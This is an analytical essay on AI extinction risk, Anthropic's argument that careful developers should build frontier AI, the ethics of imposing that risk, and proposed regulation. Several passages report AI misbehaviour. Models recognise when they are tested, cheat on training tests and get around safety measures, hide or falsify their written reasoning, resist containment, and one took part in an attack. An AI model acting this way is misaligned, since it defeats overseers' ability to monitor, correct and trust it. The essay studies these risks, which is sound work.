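Newspapers led with the 10 percent probability of human extinction, a number nobody is well placed to know. The remark about the plan is much better evidence, because Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

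Hubinger and Coxon appear to agree about the size of the danger, the state of the science and Anthropic's good intentions, but Hubinger stayed at the company and Coxon left. More facts about Anthropic would probably not settle their disagreement, which is about how much a careful developer can do about the danger.

### What a probability of extinction means

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes extinction will happen. An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at one in 300 by counting past fires, but Hubinger has no comparable events to count. His 10 percent means he thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

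Such figures can still be good or bad. If it rains on about one in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated, and it makes sense to rely on the next forecast. Nobody can build a record like that for forecasts of human extinction.

The answers also change with the question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the survey asked about this happening because people failed to control advanced AI, the figure was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be smaller. Different respondents answered the two questions, so some of the gap may be chance, but an estimate that can double when the question gets narrower isn't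 very reliable.

Estimates differ so widely mainly because each one is a product of several guesses. To die out at the hands of a superintelligence, people must first build one, then fail to align it, and then fail to stop it. Suppose that one researcher puts these chances at 80, 50 and 50 percent, while another puts them at 10, 20 and 20:

80% × 50% × 50% = 20%

10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4%

Neither researcher holds a wild opinion about any single step, yet one total is 50 times the other.

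People disagree most about the first step. The computer scientist Cal Newport is among those who would give it a very low probability. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. He thinks the only dangerous systems are agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and days to work without supervision, and that companies could simply stop building them. Two months after Newport wrote this in September, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude had helped to produce. The proof is some evidence against a low limit on AI abilities, though it doesn't show that such a system could escape human control.

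The later steps are hard to narrow down because researchers don't agree on how to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to tell whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

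Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that when a danger is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, the precautionary principle calls for people to evaluate the risk carefully before they take it. Their argument requires only that nobody can show the chance to be negligible, so it doesn't depend on Hubinger's rough estimate of 10 percent.

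### Fixed and avoidable risk

Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. He and the people who talk of gambling can both be partly right. Call the fixed part the chance of catastrophe that would remain however carefully a developer applied everything anyone now knows. Call the avoidable part the chance that carelessness causes a catastrophe when the fixed part hasn't. The world comes through only if it escapes both:

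Total risk = 1 − (1 − fixed part) × (1 − avoidable part)

Suppose that care cuts the avoidable risk from 28 percent to 5 percent. If the fixed risk is 2 percent, the total falls from 29 percent to 7 percent. If the fixed risk is 90 percent, the same care lowers the total only from 93 percent to 90.5 percent.

The last column of these invented figures gives the chance of success above which a developer would do more good by trying to get everybody to stop than by building. This holds if the developer must choose between the two, if building would certainly displace a careless rival, and if a complete stop would remove the risk.

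| Fixed part | Total risk, careless developer | Total risk, careful developer | Break-even chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| 30% | 50% | 33.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 93% | 90.5% | 2.5% |

Someone who accepts the top row should build unless a worldwide stop is very likely, while someone who accepts the bottom row should campaign for a stop even if it is unlikely. They can reach these different conclusions even if they share every moral value and have the same opinion of Anthropic's staff.

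The fixed part of the risk is fixed only for a developer who builds now. Research could make some of it avoidable, much as antiseptics let surgeons prevent infections that skill alone could not. This is the best reason for slowing down even if the fixed part is large today. The fixed part probably also differs between dangers. Developers already know a good deal about keeping a model from helping someone make a pathogen, but much less about keeping control of a system smarter than they are.

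### The case that care removes little of the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case that much of the risk remains whoever builds the system, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards behavior, and that many different aims can produce the same behavior while a system is still weak. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's aims could likewise end up far from what its developers rewarded, and that a superintelligence with such aims would have both a reason to remove people as obstacles and the ability to do it.

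Their next point matters most for the "right people" argument. Engineers learned to build safe rockets and reactors from failures they survived. With superintelligence, these critics argue, the first test that counts is on a system that can already overpower its makers, so they would not get a second attempt if it failed. A careful developer will have run more tests beforehand than a careless one, but those tests will have been on weaker systems.

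Bengio and colleagues describe the technical problem similarly. Developers may fail to state precisely what they want, and an AI may then follow their wording in a way that defeats their purpose. Even if developers state the goal perfectly, an AI may learn a different one that happens to produce the right behavior during training and safety tests but not in use. They cite experiments in which models trained with more computing power became more prone to deception.

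They do write, however, that the less cautious a developer is, the greater the danger of losing control. They also believe that a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own could be much safer. If they are right, most of the risk that care can't remove comes from AI agents rather than AI in general, and a developer's choice of what to build matters more than its caution. The leading companies, including those that stress safety, have all chosen to build agents.

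David Krueger, an AI researcher who has called for a moratorium, helped write a 2025 paper on a danger that would remain even if AI systems were well aligned. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies no longer need people, and people may gradually lose their influence over both without any machine seizing power. A single developer, however careful, could do very little to prevent this.

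David Robinson, who is not especially worried about extinction, supports part of this view. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 major launches before he resigned in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that alignment is a science problem and not an engineering one, because "we don't know how". An organization with enough money, staff and discipline can solve an engineering problem, but it can't plan when a scientific discovery will happen.

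Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but that alone doesn't imply a 90 percent chance of disaster. To reach that figure, one also has to believe that training goes badly wrong by default and that almost nothing researchers learn from weaker models will hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both, but their evidence is largely analogies, and comparisons with evolution or rocketry don't yield a percentage.

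### The case that care removes most of it

People who think the fixed part is small expect disasters to come from ordinary failures, such as a test environment with a hole in it or an alarm that nobody read. The remedy for those is operational excellence, meaning discipline in carrying out known procedures. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its filters for dangerous chemistry and biology. Diligence could have caught that gap without a scientific breakthrough.

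Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met there had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

The other half of the case is that developers can fail many times and recover. A badly behaved chatbot embarrasses its maker, who then learns how to prevent the behavior in the next one. OpenAI has long called this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually and learning from what happens. One of its employees, who posts as roon, told critics that the policy had been "a massive success", and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how the industry found out. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 paper on cooperation while at OpenAI,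 now regrets promoting the idea. He accepts that some things can only be learned from use, but objects that companies took iterative deployment as permission to ship products with known flaws, which taught them nothing.

Care has clearly helped to limit misuse. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A careless company could have released the same models in February, letting attackers look for those weaknesses first.

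For loss of control, the case depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones. They will if stronger models resemble weaker ones and if tests show how a model behaves when no one is testing it. Both assumptions are in doubt. Coxon told Axios that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

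The record so far isn't enough to show which view is right, since under either one developers would find problems in weak models and mostly fix them. The trend as models improve would be better evidence. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have said that their more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time but can do more harm when they don't, which partly supports each view.

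Mowshowitz thinks that if the problems are hard but within reach of Anthropic's methods, the company is in decent shape and needs to tidy up some of its operations. If the problems are well beyond those methods, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone".

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is the most detailed attempt by a developer to show that its own gamble is small. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

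Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder cases. The safeguards offer less assurance in the most serious case, since Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment is that pervasive.

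METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

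An AI model may do no harm because it behaves well or because it is too weak to do much damage. METR's verdict of "low risk" rests more on the second reason. This weakens the "right people" argument more than the words "low risk" suggest, because a careless developer with equally limited models would have received much the same rating. The verdict is evidence that Anthropic's care had not yet been seriously tested, not that it makes no difference.

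Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It asked for small wording changes and clarifications but removed nothing, and it deserves some credit for letting such criticism be published.

The reassurance that limited capability provides is also temporary. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of Anthropic's private data and dealt with the danger that AI speeds up AI research. It again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's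 accompanying estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year lasts six months, though the plausible range for the speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that by late November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

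The sources gave two technical reasons for thinking that no developer can make building AI safe. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in training, which can include getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their written reasoning from the people checking it, or write a misleading version. Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for the optimists' argument, because developers can't learn from current models without seeing what they are doing.

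This is testimony from anonymous people about systems no outsider can examine. "Many employees" might be a tenth of the staff or most of it, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the report doesn't contradict METR, which assessed July's models. If the risk was low mainly because the models' capability was limited, much stronger models would be expected to alarm the people working with them.

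The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would stop customers from misusing them but would do less to prevent loss of control. A developer's own researchers give a model more freedom and more valuable access than customers do, and Anthropic's risk report rates a catastrophe from misalignment as more likely in internal use than in outside use. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

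### What would make a developer stop

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely is important because the "right people" argument only compares a careful developer with a careless one, so it sets no level of risk at which the careful developer should stop. In the bottom row of the table, the careful developer's system has a 90.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under this argument, the developer should still build it, because the rival's system has a 93 percent chance.

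But the promise sets a very high bar for stopping, because Anthropic would have to conclude that safe AI is impossible, and impossibility is hard to establish. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan evidently doesn't meet the test. A hundred failed experiments wouldn't meet it either, because the next might succeed. If METR is right that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, the company could also unknowingly pass the point at which it ought to stop.

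The alternative is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer stops unless it can show that the risk is acceptably low. When the evidence is unclear, as it is now, this rule would halt work that Amodei's rule lets continue. Coxon similarly wrote that anyone who hurries into this work should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a unilateral commitment of this kind until the company dropped it in early 2026, a change Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility.

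Developers have slowed down for narrower reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. The company bore the burden of proof in that case, where the danger was specific, OpenAI had described it in advance, and the Hugging Face attack had just provided an example. In the same week, Anthropic announced that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. In making these decisions, neither company judged whether superintelligence can be made safe at all, and no company has published a test for that.

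Employees may force developers to face this objection sooner than any policy does. Few people can train a frontier model, so a company can overrule a few worried researchers but would struggle to replace most of its research staff. Coxon appealed to these people directly, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Some of Mills's sources fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

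The usual objection to stopping is that a less careful rival would take over. That matters less the larger the part of the risk that no developer can remove. If that part is 90 percent, stopping is the better choice even if the leader's example has only a slim chance of persuading the rest of the world to stop. The leader might well create that chance by saying publicly that it stopped because it could not make the technology safe.

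## The objection that no company may take this risk without public consent

Even if a careful developer lowers the total risk, it exposes billions of people to a danger they never accepted. Coxon wrote that no private company was entitled to start such a gamble. Developers usually answer that the danger would exist without them, because someone else would build the technology. Philosophers studied this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

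### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defending arms exports in July 2002 by saying that stopping them would mean "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) had already examined this excuse. Its main example is a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such work, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job. The same excuse would justify almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet Glover judges acts by their consequences, and he finds the excuse hard to refute on those terms.

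Glover deals first with people who say that their own act makes only a tiny difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt nobody, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, everyone who adds to it is responsible for a share, even one too small to notice. An AI company that says it speeds up the race only slightly reasons like the bandits. If ten companies each bring dangerous systems forward by a month, each has taken away a month of safety work.

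The weapons scientist makes a stronger claim, that refusing would change nothing. Glover doesn't think the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", works against this claim. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair test has to describe the act in full. Here the act is taking such a job when someone equally able would otherwise take it, and if all scientists did that, still nothing would change. A test that ignores what other people will do can also give terrible advice. It might tell a country to disarm alone among armed enemies because the world would be better if every country disarmed.

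Glover thinks looking for side effects is more promising. A scientist who turns down the job can do useful research instead. A refusal on principle may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, in what Glover calls a spiral, much as people sell a currency because others are selling it. But he accepts that side effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospect of work may do no harm by accepting the job.

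A frontier developer has far more influence than that scientist. If a leading AI company shut down because it feared causing human extinction, governments and its rivals' employees would notice.

The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway often fails for individual employees. The career advice group 80,000 Hours once emphasized this argument, but Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, retreated from it because employers often can't find a suitable substitute for a skilled worker and leave the job unfilled. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a recruit makes the firm bigger without displacing anyone. This is probably true of AI companies, which compete hard for a small number of top researchers.

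### Responsibility for one's own acts

Some philosophers object that consequences aren't all that matters. Bernard Williams thought it also matters how a person's own decision contributes to an outcome. In his best-known example, a traveler arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveler shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought the right choice was not obvious, though it would be if only the number of deaths mattered. He did not say that the traveler should refuse.

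Glover calls this kind of view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. He thinks it overvalues keeping one's own hands clean, since other people usually suffer for it. In the example, nineteen captives would die so that the traveler could avoid killing one.

The "right people" argument compares a careful developer to the traveler, who does something dangerous to prevent something worse. But the traveler did nothing to create the threat, while each frontier developer is part of the threat that its rivals cite to justify themselves. A developer that sees itself as the traveler is therefore one of the soldiers in its rivals' view.

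A similar point came up in an online argument about Anthropic's staff. One participant, who thought that plans like Anthropic's could do good, said that building AI differs from murder because a victim lives if the would-be murderer holds back, whereas if one AI company holds back, another may kill everyone anyway. The other replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to succeed. One company's withdrawal might save nobody, but the first participant treats the other developers' plans as fixed, when many of those developers are making the same calculation.

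### When everyone reasons this way

Suppose that five developers are about equally advanced. If any one of them quit, the other four would reach superintelligence a month later. If all five quit, the rest of the world would take five years longer to reach it. Each developer can truthfully say that quitting alone would delay superintelligence by only a month, but the delay from all five quitting is twelve times the sum of those separate delays. These figures are invented, but the same gap appears whenever the "someone else" who would carry on if one leading developer quit is the other leading developers.

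Some decision theorists think that people in this position should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. In functional decision theory, a formal version of this idea, people treat a decision as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, and choose the output that would have the best results. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, has conceded that it is fair to criticize him from this perspective. He also says that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety has in practice been correlated with similar policies at other funders, including Dustin Moskovitz. If so, the relevant question is what would have happened if all of them had declined to invest. Tallinn has tried to imagine a world in which he declined, and it does not seem obviously better to him.

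Wei Dai, who did decline, prefers ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics and does not rely on this theory. Dai suspects that people's values and risk tolerance differ too much for one person's choice to be much evidence of another's.

The excuse also works less well the more widely people accept it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, describes the worry that people would use the excuse to rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior. Glover answers in part that someone may have good reason to keep such a moral view secret. AI executives, by contrast, have published their version, so any rival can adopt it.

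Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, accepts most of the objection but still defends working there (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He does not believe AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone developing superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it instead. He adds that people can misuse this justification, for example when they simply "want to be part of the action".

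Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. If every developer were willing to stop as long as the others did, each might have a duty to act on the policy it wanted all of them to follow. But some developers say they will continue regardless, so we can't infer their choices from Anthropic's. This is a good answer to the demand that Anthropic stop alone, but a weaker defense of the safety-minded developers as a group, since they could stop together and leave only those determined to race. How much that would help depends on how far behind the remaining developers are.

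The excuse that others would build AI anyway is strongest for someone whose refusal nobody would notice and who would quickly be replaced by an equally able person who would do more harm. A leading company whose main rivals are making the same excuse has the weakest claim to it. A developer that builds AI only because others would if it didn't should want a rule that stops everyone, itself included. Carlsmith accepts this and wants Anthropic to be ready to support such a rule. He also thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race even without one.

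### Imposing a risk on other people

A surgeon may recommend an operation that has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient, but may not perform it if the patient refuses, however good the odds. Weighing expected benefits against expected harms leaves out this need for consent. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that such weighing makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger and exposing someone else to the same danger for the same gain.

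The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), describes other reasonable judgments that this method rules out. Someone especially worried about large disasters might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die:

1 in 1,000 × 1 death = 0.001 expected deaths

1 in 100,000 × 50 deaths = 0.0005 expected deaths

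That preference is inconsistent with the method, because the second option has fewer expected deaths. Under the method, exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death is also better than exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each, since 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Many people would think it fairer to spread the danger. Human extinction would be the largest possible disaster, so a special aversion to large disasters is a strong reason not to risk it. The fairness problem is smaller here, because extinction would kill everyone.

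The alternative is to start from people's rights. If you have a right that I not kill you, you also seem to have a right that I not raise your chance of dying. But then I would violate your rights by driving a car in your town. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights has to be before imposing it stops being a violation itself. He saw that a fixed limit, such as one in a million, fits badly with the usual idea of rights. On that idea, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is hard to say why some probabilities of harm should be too small to count.

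Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't work either. Any resident could veto all driving in town, and Hansson notes that people would constantly block one another. Developers' best reply to the consent objection is therefore that society accepts many risks nobody individually agreed to, from traffic to power stations, and could not function otherwise.

Hansson suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may override it when the risk is part of a fair exchange. For example, people may expose each other to the risks of driving because the permission is mutual. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, as long as the whole system is equitable and works to the advantage of each person exposed.

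AI development does not yet look like a mutual exchange of risk, as driving is. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly 0.12 percent over a decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, over 80 times as high. Almost everyone uses the roads, and drivers need a license and insurance. People outside the AI companies cannot impose a comparable danger in return, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate.

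Developers can fairly say that they face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and that the benefits could be very widespread. Someone with an incurable disease might gladly accept the gamble. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio replies that it is better to cure cancer somewhat later than to risk everyone's life to cure it sooner. He calls AI risk an economic externality, a cost that a company's decisions impose on others, and notes that many who argue for speed are very rich and stand to profit. A fair exchange might be possible if the public shared in the gains and had a say in the risks, but nobody has agreed on the terms.

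A developer may also deny that it is imposing a risk, because its entry lowers the overall risk. In the earlier example, a careful newcomer cut everyone's chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 24. Almost anyone would agree to its entry if those were the only two possibilities. But people might prefer that nobody built the technology, and each new developer makes that harder to arrange. Someone who prefers a 24 percent risk to a 30 percent one has not thereby agreed to bear it when a risk close to zero might be possible.

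### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to individual developers is dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a project that any one of several groups could carry out alone. Each group cares only about the common good, but each may misjudge whether the project is worthwhile. If it is in fact harmful, it goes ahead as long as one group thinks otherwise. With N independent groups, each with a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one proceeds is:

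1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, the result is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

With ten groups the chance is 65 percent. None of them has to be selfish or biased, and their average judgment may be sound, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

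AI developers do not fit the model perfectly, because their judgments are not independent. They hire from one another and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistake together, the chance of a harmful project going ahead would stay at 10 percent. But five companies' agreement that AI is worth building would then be little better evidence than one company's opinion.

The "right people" argument also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. In the model, a group that thinks the project is harmful stays out. A developer that accepts the argument may join a project it thinks is harmful because someone else has already started. One overoptimistic group could therefore bring in several others that would never have begun on their own.

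The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, since a single refusal can block them. If a pause in AI development needed all five developers to agree, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 41 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence, although they may still disagree. Each can also discount its own judgment, assuming that if its decision matters, it is probably the most optimistic group. In one version of their model, a group deciding alone should proceed if it estimates that the project has any positive value. With four groups, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The standard deviation here measures how much the true value of such projects typically varies.

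If neither remedy is practical, a group can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to an institution such as a legislature or a court. This remedy is the most directly relevant to consent. But until lawmakers decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, a developer that defers to the law learns only that nobody has forbidden it.

Deferring to others also has drawbacks. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published their findings because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy out of public view. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that they admit history does not clearly support their principle. Glover values "acts of moral independence" because they weaken social pressure. But the case for deferring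 is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, and nobody could undo the release of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

### What public consent would consist of

Nobody can ask all eight billion people for consent, and if everyone had to agree, a single refusal would block AI development. Consent would have to come through institutions, as it does for nuclear power. The public would need to know roughly what developers believe about the danger, and someone answerable to voters would need the power to refuse permission or withdraw it later. An American law could provide this for Americans, but they are only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

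The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Under the first condition, even a company that had solved alignment would need the public's agreement, though the statement did not say how to measure that agreement. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

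Polls are the obvious way to measure public consent. At about the same time, the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored the existing approach of fast development with little regulation. That 64 percent combines people who would permit superhuman AI one day with people who never would. Few respondents are likely to object to waiting for proof of safety when the question mentions no downside to waiting. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition.

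Gallup asked a better question in spring 2025, because each answer involved a tradeoff. Eighty percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is good evidence that most Americans would trade some speed for safety, but because the question also covered data security, it is weaker evidence of their views on extinction risk.

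Neither question tested the "right people" argument. To do that, a pollster would have to ask whether people want a careful company to build superintelligence if a careless one, or China, would otherwise build it first. Some of the 64 percent might say yes.

Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent. People answer in a few seconds, often about something they have barely considered, and their answers aren't binding. A majority's opinion also doesn't obviously entitle a company to risk the lives of the minority. Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given, and the existing ones are evidence that Americans have not agreed to a race. The popularity of chatbots doesn't show consent either, since someone who uses one to write a letter has not agreed to the development of superintelligence.

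### Who decides in practice

So far the White House has intervened more directly than Congress, acting against Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz calls the aftermath an "ad hoc licensing regime". More than 100 American institutions regained access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the public was still waiting for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

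The episode weakens the claim that governments can't control this technology, since officials were able to keep frontier models from the public. But it was a poor example of democratic consent. An ad hoc regime gives the public no settled rule to debate and companies no clear standard to meet. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from training a stronger one.

Courts may limit what governments can do. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants lawyers to look for cases that would establish that the First Amendment protects creating, distributing and using frontier AI as forms of expression. Ball thinks mild regulation would survive such a ruling. Mowshowitz expects officials to work around any ruling that seems unacceptable in practice. If courts did strongly protect AI development, even a law with majority support might not stop a project.

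The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September, gives the administration some influence over how companies check their models. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw, and Congress never voted on the terms.

Bills in Congress range from reporting rules to a ban. Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers models based on their capabilities. Reporting would help the public judge the danger, but wouldn't by itself let anyone refuse it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and halt work on other advanced AI until the federal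 government had adopted comprehensive rules. Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding toward a cliff, who should "hit the brakes" and not just slow down.

The bill addresses the consent objection more fully than any voluntary accord, because elected lawmakers would decide before anyone built the technology. A permanent ban is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would allow development once scientists and the public were satisfied, though a later Congress could repeal the ban. The bill's main weakness is that it would not bind developers in other countries, so its supporters need an answer to Amodei's argument about China.

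### Amodei's proposals and the reply that developers want regulation

Amodei rejects a ban. In November he set out five principles for legislation instead:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators would check companies from the inside.
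4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

These principles go beyond Amodei's position in June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes, which regulators can ground until they meet safety standards. He wanted mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's deployment if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. The November principles would also apply before deployment, while a company is training a model or using it internally. This matters because loss of control could begin inside the company.

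Amodei also explained why he had not asked for such rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore first supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

This is a serious reply to the consent objection, because a company that asks for the government to have the power to block its models is not claiming a right to decide alone. But Amodei's principles mostly concern how companies build superintelligence, not whether they should, and he has already answered the second question himself by ruling out a pause. Anthropic also continues to build while it waits for Congress, so the public bears the risk before it gets a vote.

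Critics think the rules would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said the proposed waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might later do. Official approval could then reassure the public without making anyone safer. If they are right, the public would appear to give informed consent under the second principle but would lack the information needed to do so.

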